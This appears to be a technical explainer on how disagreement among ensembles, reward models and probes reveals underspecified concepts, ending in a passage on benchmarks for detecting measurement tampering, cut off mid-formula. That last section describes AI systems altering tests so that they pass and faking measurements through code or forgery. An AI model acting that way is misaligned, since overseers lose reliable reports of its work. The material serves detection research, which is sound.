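# Disagreement among reward models and among probes as a sign of underspecified concepts in language models

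## Why one training set supports several concepts

Disagreement detection is a machine learning technique for finding questions that a training set doesn't answer. An engineer trains several models on the same data, runs them all on a new input, and takes any difference in their outputs as a sign that the data doesn't determine the answer. Researchers first tried this mainly on image classifiers and have since applied it to language models, especially to reward models, which score a language model's answers, and probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal states.

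An old story about tanks shows what the technique is for. In the 1980s, the story goes, the Pentagon wanted a neural network that could spot tanks hidden behind trees. A research team took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The network classified every test picture correctly, but its answers on a new set of photographs were random. Eventually someone noticed that the team had taken every tank picture on a cloudy day and every empty picture on a sunny one, so a network could pass the test using only the sky's appearance.

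This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, finds contradictory details and no primary source, and traces the likely seed to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The contradictions are useful all the same, because each version supplies another rule that would have sorted the photographs:

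- the picture contains a tank;
- the sky is overcast (or, in some tellings, clear);
- the shadows fall at a morning angle, because the army used the range before lunch;
- the print is slightly darker, because someone developed that roll of film differently.

Testing the network on the held-out photographs would show whether it had memorised individual pictures, but not which of these four rules it had learned, because those photographs came from the same days and the same rolls of film as the training photographs.

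Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated the story with a real image classifier, which they trained on tanks in bright weather and forests in dark weather. It separated the training pictures perfectly. When they ran it on similar pictures with less of this bias, the end of the ranking that should have held tanks held more pictures without one. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels using a different feature. Looking at two of the pictures on which the classifiers differed most was enough to see that one responded to brightness and the other to tanks. The demonstration is a few rows of images, with no accuracy figures or description of the algorithm, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence that the method works.

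### Underspecification

The general name for the tank problem is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar predictive risk, meaning average error on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in it favours x = 3 over x = 7.

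A concept is underspecified when several functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. An input on which they differ is an underspecified case. Each function is a hypothesis about what the labels meant.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data rewards the wrong rule. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest partly on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. Repeated training runs should therefore all produce the same flaw, whereas runs of an underspecified pipeline should give varying results. To test for underspecification, they changed only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, checked that ordinary test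 accuracy stayed the same, and measured behaviour on specially designed inputs. They found variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Disagreement is a limited test, however, because comparing runs exposes only the flaws that differ between them.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how large the variation can be in a language model. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model Google released in 2018, 100 times on one dataset, MNLI. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a particular task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer changed.

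McCoy and colleagues then tested each run on new MNLI examples and on HANS, a diagnostic set of sentences on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "it follows" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. This works well on MNLI but gives the wrong answer for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". In the HANS rows below, the second sentence never follows from the first, and guessing would score 50%.

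| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, prepositional phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

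These models could not be told apart by their MNLI scores, yet training seems to have produced at least two kinds of solution rather than random variations on one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 models, which found that those that coped with word-overlap sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of low training error). McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the models would vary even more if BERT's pretraining were also repeated.

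### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI have based a safety proposal on this observation. In the primer *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), including Armstrong, argue that nearly all human concepts outside mathematics are labels for bundles of correlated features. Their example is death. For most of history, when people died, their hearts stopped, they became permanently unresponsive and their brains began to decay. The stopped heart was the easiest of these to check. Heart surgery made it possible for the heart to stop without the other two happening. A police robot that still defined death as a stopped heart would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this separation of features "model splintering". Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept to cases where its features have separated,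 while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Under the proposal, the system first generates candidate extensions of the concept, then either consults its overseers about the cases where the candidates differ or acts in a way that is tolerable under all of them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Filan, Armstrong describes a toy version. A training set contains smiling faces with the word "happy" written on the image and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". Both the expression and the text explain the labels. A system that pursues the text, and later gains the power to edit images, will write "happy" on sad faces. A better system would detect that the text and the expression no longer have to match, and would propose both as candidates for what its reward meant.

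It is hard to decide which candidates are worth generating. In Armstrong's example, a system must distinguish an image of one handwritten zero above another from an image of a one above a one. A person sees two distinguishing features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the image contains hundreds, since any curve of either zero would also work. According to Armstrong, unlabelled data determines which features matter. If the system encounters many images of a zero above a one, it is useful to separate the top digit from the bottom one, but a different split is useful if it encounters digits with mismatched halves.

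Filan presses Armstrong on how many extensions are possible. One could always want a high bank balance, or want a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both goals fit everything observed so far, and no cautious compromise between them is possible once the blockchain reaches that length. Armstrong replies that one should ignore a reversal for which there is no evidence, and concedes that his cautious mixture is a placeholder for a method. His reply seems right about the blockchain, but it relies on a human sense of which changes are relevant, which is part of what the system was supposed to learn. A disagreement between two abstract goals may also be hard to present to a person for judgment, whereas a person can settle one between two image classifiers by looking at a photograph. Armstrong regards the ease of extrapolation as mostly an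 experimental question.

### Reward models and overoptimization

In language models the problem arises most directly in the reward model, which scores how good a response is. Developers show people a prompt x with two responses and record which one they prefer. They then train a model r to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

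P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. Two reward models may therefore give different scores and still represent the same preferences. Comparing them requires fixing the zero point first, which Eisenstein and colleagues do with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

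The preferences themselves can also fit more than one concept. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, a reward model can fit most of the data by favouring either quality or length. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when one model selected its highest-scoring response from many candidates, the other models gave that response lower scores than the selecting model did.

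In best-of-n sampling, the language model, or policy, produces n responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Both methods shift the responses away from the kind that people compared for the training set, towards responses on which the hypotheses that fit those comparisons can differ more.

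To limit the drift, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and λ sets how strongly it is penalized. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The penalty treats all movement away from the initial policy alike. Eisenstein and colleagues object that it doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that the policy should move wherever the improvement is real.

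What happens without enough restraint is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward. The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, best-of-n followed

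gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is a better test than most fitted curves get. Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. The KL penalty gave no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their judge was also perfectly consistent, as human judges are not.

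### Probes

Whereas a reward model scores text, a probe uses a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents the text at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, so that the sum is high for one class and low for the other. A layer often has thousands of activations, while the labelled examples may number only hundreds, so many sets of weights can separate the training examples perfectly, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10. Some sets of weights may track truth, and others a feature that happened to accompany it, such as how familiar the statement is.

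The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC applies to any detector that outputs a score, including one that scores inputs by how much several models disagree about them.

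### The parts of a disagreement detector

A disagreement detector needs an ensemble, which is a set of models that all fit the training data, and a measure of how much their outputs differ. Training with new random seeds may be enough to produce an ensemble, as with BERT, but models trained this way can all learn the same easy feature, so some algorithms force them to differ. For labels, the measure can be the share of pairs of models that disagree; an average pair of the BERT runs differed on 6.9% of MNLI examples. For scores, it can be the variance or standard deviation. Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and another response scores of 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, −1.0 and 3.0. Both responses average 2.0, but the standard deviations are about 0.14 and 1.9.

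The detector also needs a threshold above which the spread counts as a warning, and an action to take when it does. The system can abstain, ask a person, or penalise the response, for example by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which leaves the first response above at 1.86 and the second at 0.08. The choice of threshold depends on the action, because a false alarm that lowers the reward by a few points does less harm than one that takes up an expert's afternoon.

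Such a detector can go wrong when the members disagree on a question with a settled answer. In one MNLI example, the premise is that more than 100 judges, lawyers and dignitaries attended a gathering, and the hypothesis is that 152 judges and lawyers showed up. The hypothesis plainly does not follow from the premise, nor does the premise rule it out, yet exactly half of the 100 BERT runs got this wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such examples lie close to a decision boundary that is roughly the same in all the runs. Members can also disagree because the people who supplied the labels disagreed, in which case more data of the same kind will not make the members agree.

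Runs can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing on a matter that the data left open or on a plain mistake. All 100 runs gave the wrong label to the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI test examples. Some of those examples are arguably mislabelled in the dataset, but in one, a creature nods in the first sentence and shakes its head from side to side in the second, and every run failed to label the pair a contradiction. A clearer example comes from HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer both on sentences with subject and object swapped and on passives. Accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, so a detector would have had some disagreement to detect. On the passives no run scored above 4%, so nearly every pair of runs agreed on nearly every wrong answer, and a disagreement threshold low enough to catch those cases would also flag almost everything else.

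## Training classifiers to disagree on new inputs

All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs used the same shortcut almost every time on the passive sentences in HANS. A new seed changes the course of training but not which patterns are easiest to learn. Researchers call the tendency to learn the easiest pattern simplicity bias, and it affects every member of an ensemble in the same way.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used a version of Waterbirds to test classifiers trained to disagree. Each image in the dataset combines a waterbird or a landbird with a background of water or land. They kept only the training images in which bird and background matched, so a classifier could fit every label from the background alone. The test set had all four combinations, and each method's score was its accuracy on the combination it handled worst. An ensemble of two independently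 trained networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using a few labelled images like those in the test set to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned much about birds. With the same kind of selection, the better of two classifiers trained to disagree scored 82.4%.

Models trained with different random seeds can all learn the same blend of features rather than a single feature. In a toy problem with three numbers as inputs, independently trained models all relied on roughly the same blend of the three, while models trained to disagree moved towards relying on different numbers.

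### DivDis

DivDis, a method from Lee and colleagues, uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data from the setting where the classifier will have to work. In their running example, the source data shows cows on grass and camels on sand, while the target data also includes cows on sand. A classifier that responds to the animal and one that responds to the ground both fit the source data, but they label a cow on sand differently.

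DivDis trains both inside one network. A shared body turns each picture into features, and N separate output layers, called heads, turn those features into predictions. Each head is a member of the ensemble and represents one hypothesis. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the developer sets.

L_xent is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head assigns to the correct label, averaged over the source data. Minimizing it trains every head to fit the labels.

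L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)).

Mutual information compares how often each pair of outputs occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads were statistically independent. Suppose the target data contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads respond to the ground, both output "cow" half the time and "camel" the other half, and the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one responds to the animal and the other to the ground, all four pairs of outputs are equally common and the mutual information is zero.

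DivDis penalises mutual information between heads. Rewarding different answers directly would be simpler, but it would let one head copy another and reverse its answers on the target data. The two would then disagree everywhere while using the same feature. Their mutual information would still be 0.69, the same as if they agreed completely, so DivDis penalises both cases equally.

Mutual information has a loophole of its own, because a head that answers "cow" to every target picture is statistically independent of every other head. The regulariser closes it:

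L_reg(fᵢ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

It penalises a head whose overall proportions of answers depart from an expected distribution p(y), which the developer can usually copy from the source labels. Removing it lowered the Waterbirds score from 82.4% to 77.5% but made no real difference on two tests with photographs of faces.

Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because the network processes both a source batch and a target batch. On a toy problem, both heads first learned the same easy rule and began to differ only later, as the mutual information fell.

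### How many labels it takes to pick a head

To choose between the heads, DivDis sorts the target inputs by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, and a person labels the m inputs with the largest totals. DivDis then keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Labelling a cow in the desert helps because the two heads disagree about it, whereas they agree about a cow on grass. On images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head, and labelling 32 randomly chosen inputs also worked. A person can sometimes choose a head without any target labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions that drive each head's prediction. On the joined images, one head's map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle.

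For randomly chosen labels, Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to select the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. The proof first notes that the best head must win if every measured error rate lies within Δ/2 of the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random samples can stray, limits the chance that one head's estimate misses by more than that to 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding up this chance over N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

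With two heads, a gap of 30 percentage points and 95% confidence, the bound is 2(1.39 + 3.00)/0.09, or 98 labels. With 20 heads it rises only to 149. With two heads and a gap of 10 points it rises to 877, but picking the wrong head then does less damage. The bound is pessimistic compared with the experiments, most of which used 16 labels. It also doesn't apply to them, because it assumes the inputs to label are chosen at random, and the experiments used the inputs with the most disagreement. It only concerns finding the best available head, which may still be a poor one.

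### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time, called D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. D-BAT trains separate networks in sequence. The first learns from the labelled data in the usual way. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training data lacks. A third would have to disagree with both, and so on. For two classes, the second network h₂ minimises

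Σ L(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃),

where the first sum runs over labelled examples, the second over unlabelled inputs x̃, and

A(x̃) = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)].

Here p₁(1) is the probability that the first network assigns to label 1 on that input. The quantity in brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn independently from each network's distribution. Training changes only the second network's weights. Suppose p₁(1) is 0.9 and p₂(1) is 0.8. The bracket is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the loss is 1.35. If training lowers p₂(1) to 0.2, the bracket rises to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 and the loss falls to 0.30.

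Pagliardini and colleagues found that training the ensemble members at the same time was unstable. Simultaneous training can also lose the simplest hypothesis, because it pushes every member away from that hypothesis. They want to keep it, since nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong.

They also prove, for a small idealised case, that the method finds a second feature. Colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first network uses colour. On every unlabelled input, colour and shape predict different labels, so the second network must use shape to disagree with the first on all of them while still fitting the training labels. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features conflict.

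The second network can disagree without learning another feature. If it can easily tell unlabelled inputs from training inputs, it can learn to give the usual answer on training inputs and the reverse on unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that large networks needed a smaller α because they found such shortcuts more easily. Too large an α can also force the second network to give wrong answers where the first was right. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from one millionth to 1.

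### Results of the first experiments

Lee and colleagues altered several benchmarks so that an irrelevant feature was completely correlated with the label in training. The comparison methods below include JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong, and Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group of examples with the highest loss. All figures are accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

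| Correlation in the training data | Guessing | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird and background | 50% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Faces: open mouth and lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Faces: "attractive" label and smile | 50% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction and negation words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

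The sentence pairs come from MNLI, the dataset on which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT. Contradictory pairs in MNLI often contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". JTT averaged 80.0% accuracy on this task and DivDis averaged 79.9%, so the whole benefit was in the worst group.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons favour DivDis. Both rival methods need some training examples that break the correlation, but there were none here, and neither method could use the unlabelled target data. In a fairer test, other methods also had labelled target examples, and DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. On the original face dataset, where some training examples do break the correlation, JTT reached 81.1% and DivDis 55.0% when the experimenters tuned both for the worst group.

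Separating features also became harder as their number grew. When each input was a collage of four small images, each of which predicted the label, one of four DivDis heads was 99.4% accurate on the handwritten digit. The best head for the hardest image, a photograph, scored 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while a network trained on that feature alone reached 68.7%.

D-BAT's results have the same pattern. When colour and shape both predicted the training labels of digits, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On digits joined to photographs of cars or trucks, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues report the better of two members, which they picked using labelled validation images without the false correlation, so these figures depend on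 outside labels too. On natural images, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% for detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital, but only from 50.4% to 51.1% for recognising household objects.

In the experiment closest to using disagreement as a warning, ensembles of four classifiers were trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then tested on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection. Ensembles whose members differed only by random seed often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9. The D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7, though their accuracy on the familiar classes was slightly lower, 91.2% against 92%. Their members had been trained to disagree on the other five classes of CIFAR-10, so they had already seen unfamiliar photographs of the same general sort as the test images.

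### Dependence on the unlabelled data and the network

The two groups disagreed about how to measure diversity. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information theoretically wrong because it is maximal for two models that give opposite answers on every unlabelled input, even though such models plainly disagree. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because it has this property.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the better measure depends on the unlabelled data, specifically on its spurious ratio. This is the share of inputs on which the misleading rule gives the correct answer. In the tank story, it is the share of photographs that the cloudy-sky rule would classify correctly, and it is close to 1 in the training set. D-BAT pushes its second member to differ from the first on every unlabelled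 input, so it works best at a ratio of 0, which is also what its proof assumes. DivDis pushes for independence, which for a balanced two-class problem means differing on half the inputs, so it works best at 0.5. In a simple two-dimensional problem, Benoit and colleagues prove that each method recovers the true rule at its best ratio. At 0.5, D-BAT's second classifier is the reverse of the misleading first one, and at 0, DivDis's solution is halfway between the true rule and the misleading one.

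The pattern also held on images that joined digits to photographs, where accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from the best one. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of members did not recover the lost accuracy. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. Both are awkward in practice because working out the ratio requires true labels, which the unlabelled data lacks.

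They also found that training for disagreement works only with help from the network's existing tendency to learn some features over others. For 100 unlabelled inputs and two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign labels, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data while producing any of them. Benoit and colleagues prove that there can be 199 hypotheses, no two of which agree on more than half of the inputs, and none of which is right on more than half. Two or three classifiers can therefore succeed only if the network already tends to learn features that people care about.

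Which features these are depends on the architecture and pretraining. On Waterbirds and the household objects, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best, and no network was best on both. Adding members did not close the gap. D-BAT with its second-best network scored 57.1% on the fully correlated Waterbirds data with either two or five members. In another test, changing only the unlabelled data reversed which of two architectures succeeded. With one unlabelled set, a simple multilayer network scored 89.2% and a ResNet (a standard image network) scored 56.7%. With the other, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%. This test covered only D-BAT, and the study used mainly images. The study also assumed that someone always picks the best member, so its failures come from the hypotheses that training produced, not from a bad choice among them.

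### Disagreeing on hard training examples

If the results depend so much on the unlabelled set, one option is to do without it. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, make the members disagree on hard examples from the training set itself. Their method, SED, keeps D-BAT's loss but multiplies it for each training example by

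weight = ensemble loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)².

An example with four times the average loss has a weight of 2/0.25 = 8 late in training, when the average is 0.5, but 16/16 = 1 early on, when the average is 4. The weighting therefore pushes the ensemble to disagree mainly on examples that are still difficult after it has learned most of the others.

SED also reduces the compute needed for training by comparing one random pair of members per batch instead of every pair, and by training only the last two layers of a pretrained network. For five members, the random pairing reduced the time for one pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53. This made it feasible to train ensembles of up to 50 members on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

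At that scale, the older methods did little to make ensemble members disagree. Five members trained with D-BAT's original loss gave an average of 1.04 different answers to a lightly corrupted photograph, compared with 1.09 for members that differed only by random seed. This may be why the choice of unlabelled images hardly mattered when Rubinstein and colleagues used D-BAT, although the work of Benoit and colleagues suggests it should.

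The members of one SED ensemble gave an average of 1.36 different answers to each ordinary ImageNet photograph and 4.11 to each photograph of something outside ImageNet's classes. Their disagreement separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.941, a modest improvement over 0.909 for a single network's confidence and 0.923 for an ensemble with varied training settings. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 85% to 82.9%. The SED ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted photographs lost far more accuracy. Its five members all gave different answers to practically every image, corrupted or not, and its accuracy fell to 1.0%, which made it useless as a classifier. Its diversity score was still slightly higher on the corrupted images, which was enough to rank them above the others.

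SED doesn't really solve the problem that DivDis and D-BAT were designed to solve. If colour and shape match in every training example, they also match in the hard ones, so disagreement on those can't reveal which feature a member uses. Rubinstein and colleagues tested SED on the original Waterbirds data, where a few training pictures do break the correlation. SED's averaged ensemble scored 80.6% there, compared with 78.3% for DivDis, but DivDis had the better single member.

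### From images to language models

These losses need only probabilities over labels, so they can apply to text as well as images. The MNLI result shows that DivDis can work on sentences, though with λ₁ at 1,000 instead of the 10 that was enough for most image tasks. That test used one dataset with one artificial correlation, and Pagliardini and colleagues tested no text. ACE, a later method, trains language models to disagree in order to detect tampered measurements. Ensembles of reward models generally rely on different random seeds instead of training the models to disagree.

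The main obstacle is choosing the unlabelled texts. For Waterbirds, the target data clearly should include birds on the wrong background. A reward model will have to score responses that the policy produces later in training, and nobody has those when training the reward model. Samples from the initial policy may contain few cases where, say, a long response is bad or a short one is good. Texts from elsewhere may contain more, but they will also differ in vocabulary and formatting, and a large language model can easily recognise where a text comes from. Models could then disagree based on the source alone, which is the shortcut D-BAT's inventors warned about. They tried generating inputs for disagreement by slightly perturbing training examples, which worked in two dimensions but not for deep networks with complex inputs.

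The variety of the data probably matters more than the amount. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used synthetic data to examine invariant learning, which looks for features that predict the label in several environments. Making the environments more diverse raised the accuracy of feature selection from 20% to 100%, a larger gain than using ten times as many examples. Training classifiers to disagree on hard training examples, as SED does, would avoid the search for texts. But the hard examples in preference data often include pairs on which people disagree, and forcing classifiers to disagree on those pairs would increase the spread without showing that the reward model's concept is underspecified.

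The selection step carries over more easily. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models label the same utterances using written definitions, and experts then concentrate on those on which the models disagree. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the models' votes, scaled to be 0 when all agree and 1 when all give different labels. Four models that split two against two score 0.5. These models differ because their developers built them separately, so they don't need to be trained to disagree.

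*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each model is from patterns of agreement alone. With nine language models of up to 3 billion parameters and 1,560 questions, these estimates did about as well as weights fitted to the correct answers. The method would not help choose between two ideal DivDis heads, because DivDis makes their answers statistically independent on the target data. Their agreement therefore gives no information about which head is right, and someone still has to supply a label.

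Compute also limits which methods are practical for language models. D-BAT trains a complete network for every member, which takes little compute for the small image networks of 2022 but a lot for a model with billions of parameters. Extra heads on a shared model add very little compute, but they can only use features that the shared part computes. Rubinstein and colleagues found that training just the last layer gave weaker detection than training the last two, with an AUROC of 0.928 instead of 0.941 on photographs outside ImageNet's classes. They suggest that the members tend to end up with similar weights because fitting a single linear layer is a convex problem, with no separate local minima for different members to reach. If they are right, linear probes should have the same difficulty, because they are also single linear layers.

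## Detecting tampered measurements with language models trained to disagree

Training models to disagree requires unlabelled inputs on which the possible concepts give different answers. Such inputs aren't readily available for most language tasks, but they are for measurement tampering. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it when the tests pass. The system may learn to write working code, or it may learn to alter the tests so that they always pass. While its programs are simple, people can check that it hasn't altered the tests. When the programs become too complex to check, people can still use them as unlabelled inputs, and on some of them the concepts "the code works" and "the tests pass" give different answers.

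*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this situation into a test for language models. Each example has a text describing some actions, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a true label. In the trusted examples, every measurement matches the true label. The untrusted examples are more varied and harder to understand, and their measurements can be wrong. When the outcome of an untrusted example is good, its measurements are almost always all positive, and the example is then called a real positive. In a fake positive, all the measurements are positive but the outcome is bad.

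"The outcome is good" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the trusted data equally well, so the trusted labels leave the concept underspecified. A detector has to score real positives higher than fake ones without seeing true labels for any untrusted examples. Its AUROC measures only how well it separates these two groups.

### Four text datasets

In the diamond dataset, a short Python program places a Diamond object in a list called the vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may remove, replace or imitate it. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example of tampering, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock after the protector has overwritten the functions behind the other two measurements. Roger and colleagues wrote 105 templates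 for such actions. Trusted programs use only the 29 easy ones, which can't make the measurements falsely indicate a diamond.

The second dataset consists of stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target and a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. The true label is GPT-4's answer to whether the account really holds the money. Trusted stories use simple language and a smaller range of plots. In some untrusted stories, the system does earn the money, but by hacking or forgery, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by spotting bad behaviour.

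Roger and colleagues call their third dataset "very artificial and convoluted". Each example has a passage and a list of rules, such as adding anger if the language is complex. A GPT model rewrites the passage according to these rules, and the detector must decide whether the last rule's condition holds. The last rule always calls for joy, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check the rewritten text for all three. In untrusted examples, other rules can add similar material.

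In the last dataset, the task is to predict whether a Python function is correct, and the measurements are the results of test cases. A function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one will pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Trusted functions have at most four lines, and Roger and colleagues removed the incorrect ones that passed any test.

| Dataset | Training examples | Fake positives among them | Language model |
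|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 | 8% | Codegen, 350 million parameters |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 13% | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | MPT, 7 billion |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 4.5% | Codegen, 2 billion |

No AI system tampers with anything in these experiments. Roger and colleagues built the fakes into fixed datasets.

### Probing for evidence of tampering

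They first trained each language model to predict the measurements from the text. To predict what a program will print, a model probably has to keep track of what is in the vault, so its activations may contain the true outcome even though its outputs don't. The predictions had AUROCs above 0.9 for diamonds and stories, but only between 0.75 and 0.84 for the other two datasets.

One simple baseline is to fine-tune a model on the trusted examples, which works if the model generalises to the outcome. Another is to use the measurement predictor's estimated probability that all the measurements will be positive, which may be lower for fakes.

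The most successful technique uses failed tampering. If someone fakes the printed contents of the vault but forgets about hardness, the measurements contradict each other. About 3,000 of the untrusted diamond programs have such inconsistent measurements. Roger and colleagues trained a linear probe on the measurement predictor's activations to separate these examples from the trusted ones, which contain no tampering. In symbols, it minimises the cross-entropy for the label

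z = 1 if all the measurements agree, 0 if they differ,

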